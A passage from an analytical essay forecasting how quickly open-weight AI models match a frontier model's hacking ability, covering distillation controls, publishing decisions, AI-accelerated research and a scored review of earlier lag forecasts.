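The value of g may be too low. With computation growing about 4.5-fold a year, g depends on how fast methods become more efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites several estimates of around three- to fourfold a year, which would put g between 14 and 18 and the delay at about two and a half months or slightly less. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures the yearly fall in the computation needed to match an existing level of capability, which is closer to a follower's situation. Its author expects a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. A 20-fold fall would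 make g about 90 and shorten the delay to a month and a half, and the 80% interval corresponds to delays of one to three months. Some of the measured progress may come from distillation, which is hard to separate from other improvements in efficiency.

The calculation also assumes that followers cannot replace the benefit of distillation they lose to controls on closed models. If open-weight teachers and followers' own data can supply half of that benefit, the controls affect only the other half, and the delay falls from 2.9 months to about 1.4. A follower that wants one narrow hacking skill needs only thousands of answers, so limits on volume might not delay it at all.

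Withholding a teacher model for three months could delay followers by the full three months or not at all, depending on how much they need the new model. The Mythos Preview case is consistent with either outcome, so the assumption that followers are delayed by half that time is just the midpoint.

If a follower doesn't publish its model, the delay depends on how far behind the next willing publisher is. On scaling01's trend lines, Moonshot would have reached Mythos Preview's level on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai on 31 December, so either could have replaced the other within eight days. The gap between countries is larger. Raschka puts the leading Chinese and American open-weight models about three months apart. A company can also weaken a model's dangerous skill before publishing it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that probably set the model back by only a few weeks.

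The decision whether to publish changes the forecast most, because only that decision can keep the window open indefinitely. If just one company holds back, the delay is similar to those from the other changes. All of these finite delays are shorter than the six-month spread in the base forecast, so a better estimate of the ordinary lag would improve the forecast more than a precise estimate of one control's effect.

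A forecast shouldn't simply add the delays together. For example, controls on distillation add no delay while the teacher is unavailable, and a follower that uses that time to build its own training tasks will depend less on the teacher when it goes on sale.

A forecaster should also update the estimate while waiting. Suppose the probability is 10% before month 4, 40% between months 4 and 6, 40% between months 6 and 10, and 10% later, spread evenly within the two middle periods. If no open-weight model has matched the ability by month 6, half of the original probability remains, and half of that will be used up two and a half months later. The new central estimate is therefore month 8.5:

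| Still unmatched after | New central estimate |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 6.5 months |
| 6 months | 8.5 months |
| 8 months | 9.5 months |

For an attacker limited to cheap hardware, the forecast is nine to 15 months after day 0, which is the central estimate plus the usual three to nine months. This forecast could be too short for an attack with many steps, because small models lose the most performance on hard problems.

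### What could break the extrapolation

Extrapolation assumes that the new ability is about as far ahead of followers as earlier ones were, which isn't true after a sudden jump. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking. If followers had kept to their own trend, they would have needed about 13 months to match it, but they took about seven months.

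They may have managed this because they could copy what produced the jump. A jump that comes from a new training method can spread as soon as others work the method out, but one that comes from far more computing power should take longer to match. scaling01 mentions a rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3, so if the rumour is true, it caught up with Mythos through further training despite being less than a third as large. One such case does not rule out a long wait after the next jump, so a forecaster who sees another jump should keep the central estimate near six or seven months and extend the top of the range to 13 or more.

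AI could also speed up the leading labs' research. Suppose the frontier and its followers both gain 14 ECI points a year and the frontier is 8 points ahead. A follower then needs about seven months to reach the frontier's current level. If the frontier's pace doubles to 28 points a year and the followers' pace stays the same, the gap after a year is 22 points. The backward-looking lag, meaning the time since the frontier was at the followers' current level, has grown only to about nine months, but a follower would need about 19 months to reach the frontier's new level. A forecast based on the backward-looking lag would predict only half the actual wait.

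There are some signs of such a speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, merged "very-high-effort" code rose from about 2% to 8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. This suggests AI is helping with programming at one company, but it is weak evidence about research as a whole, which also depends on experiments and chips.

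Followers may speed up too, since they can use AI in their own research. The window could then shrink in months even as the gap in ability grew. AI 2027, an imagined history of very fast AI progress, gives an example. Its supplement *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) measures hacking ability by the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a top five-person team would need. In the scenario's December 2027, the leading American model manages 200,000 hours and the leading Chinese one 4,000, a fiftieth as long. Interpolation between the supplement's dates suggests that the American lab passed 4,000 hours only about two and a half months earlier.

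Another developer's decision to publish can shorten the window. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind closed models when its weights came out in 2024, according to Raschka, whereas six months later DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. The window closes as soon as anyone releases an adequate model, so each additional publisher makes an early end more likely. If one company has a 50% chance of publishing a matching model within six months and another has an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one does is 65% (1 − 0.5 × 0.7).

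The window would shorten most if a company that normally keeps its models closed published one. If the second-best closed lab is two months behind the leader and publishes its model, the window lasts about two months, well below the bottom of the base range. Past lags can't predict this because they come only from companies that chose to publish. A forecaster therefore has to watch for changes in business strategy, such as when a lab that is losing customers wants to push down its competitors' prices.

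### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasters have made enough predictions about the lag for a rough check, though they often left out details needed to score them. Four can be compared with events up to early December 2026:

| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dean, April 2025 | China about 6 months behind until early 2027 | About right so far |
| Doubleword, mid-2026 | No lag by 3 December 2026 | Wrong, by about three months |
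| DeepSeek, 2026 | 3 to 6 months behind | Right on some tests, too short on others |
| scaling01, July 2026 | 8.6 to 11 months to match Mythos Preview | Probably too long, but not settled |

**AI 2027.** Dean expected China's best models to stay about six months behind the best American ones until early 2027, when China would steal an American model's weights. Dean took the six-month lag from the wider scenario. For hacking, Dean fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional security competitions, and converted scores into task lengths using the fastest human team's time on each problem. Small polls of security experts informed other parts of the supplement. In one, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would probably steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030.

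The six-month figure has been fairly accurate. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average between 2023 and 2025. The figures for hacking also look reasonable. Interpolating between Dean's dates puts the Chinese lab ten to 11 months behind in December 2025 and six months behind in December 2026. AISI measured six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025, and four to seven in July 2026. But Dean compared the labs' best internal models, which outsiders can't test, so the match with public models could be partly luck.

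Dean's forecast of absolute ability may have been slightly too cautious. It predicted that in December 2026 the best American model would complete half of the tasks that take a five-person team five hours (25 person-hours). By July, the two most reliable closed models were already completing AISI's 20-hour simulated attack in six or seven of ten attempts, though with no defenders in the network. Dean also expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026, but Moonshot and Alibaba were still launching rival models that autumn. The predicted theft is not due until 2027, and it might never become public even if it happens.

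In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword measured the backward-looking lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on 3 December 2026, about six months after Dborin wrote the piece.

Dborin did not take the date very seriously. The same calculation on 18 Artificial Analysis benchmarks gave an average lag of just under five months, with almost no trend. Open-weight models' lag on coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately.

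The prediction came closest to being right in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index at launch, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. Its weights were not yet public. Artificial Analysis then revised the index, and American labs released stronger models. On 3 December, the predicted date, Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on the separate Progress Index, with 337 points against 368 for Fable 5.2. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index. Other estimates of the gap to the leader are larger, and none is zero.

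A lag of 93 days is nearer to Dborin's five-month average than to zero, though not by much. The bigger problem was using a straight line, which will take any shrinking lag to zero if extended far enough. A few weeks later, scaling01 used the same index but fitted separate S-shaped curves to the American and Chinese scores. On those curves, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027, a year after Dborin's date. scaling01's trend lines for the ECI never crossed.

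**DeepSeek.** DeepSeek estimated that its own models were three to six months behind the frontier. This describes the present more than it predicts anything, so other tests can check it directly. The estimate presumably rests on DeepSeek's own benchmark comparisons, and the company had an interest in a small number. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, the results vary:

| Test | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Within 3 to 6 months? |
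|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months | No, shorter |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 5 months | Yes |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | More than 7 months | No, longer |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | About 8 months | No, longer |

The estimate was reasonable for short tasks but too optimistic for general ability and long attacks. It better predicted how long open-weight models would take to reach the April 2026 frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale in late October, six months after V4 Pro, and its weights followed in early November.

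**Matching Mythos Preview.** In July, scaling01 extended ECI trend lines to 161 points, the estimated score of Mythos Preview. Moonshot's line reached that score a projected 8.6 months after Anthropic's announcement, Z.ai's after 8.8 months, and the line for all the leading Chinese models after 11 months, with a 90% interval of 8.7 to 14.4.

In under five months, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but the forecast was about general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, just under seven months after the Mythos Preview announcement. That was three days before scaling01's 90% interval for Moonshot began and nearly eight weeks before the interval for Chinese models as a group. By then, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview, on the Progress Index.

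But the Progress Index is a different measure from the ECI, and the forecast will have been too long only if Kimi K3.1 Pro scores at least 161 on the ECI. That would be a gain of 5.5 points over Kimi K3 in about 14 weeks, or 20 points a year, compared with Moonshot's trend of 14. If it scores lower, the forecast will remain unresolved until another Chinese model reaches 161 or its intervals end in 2027.
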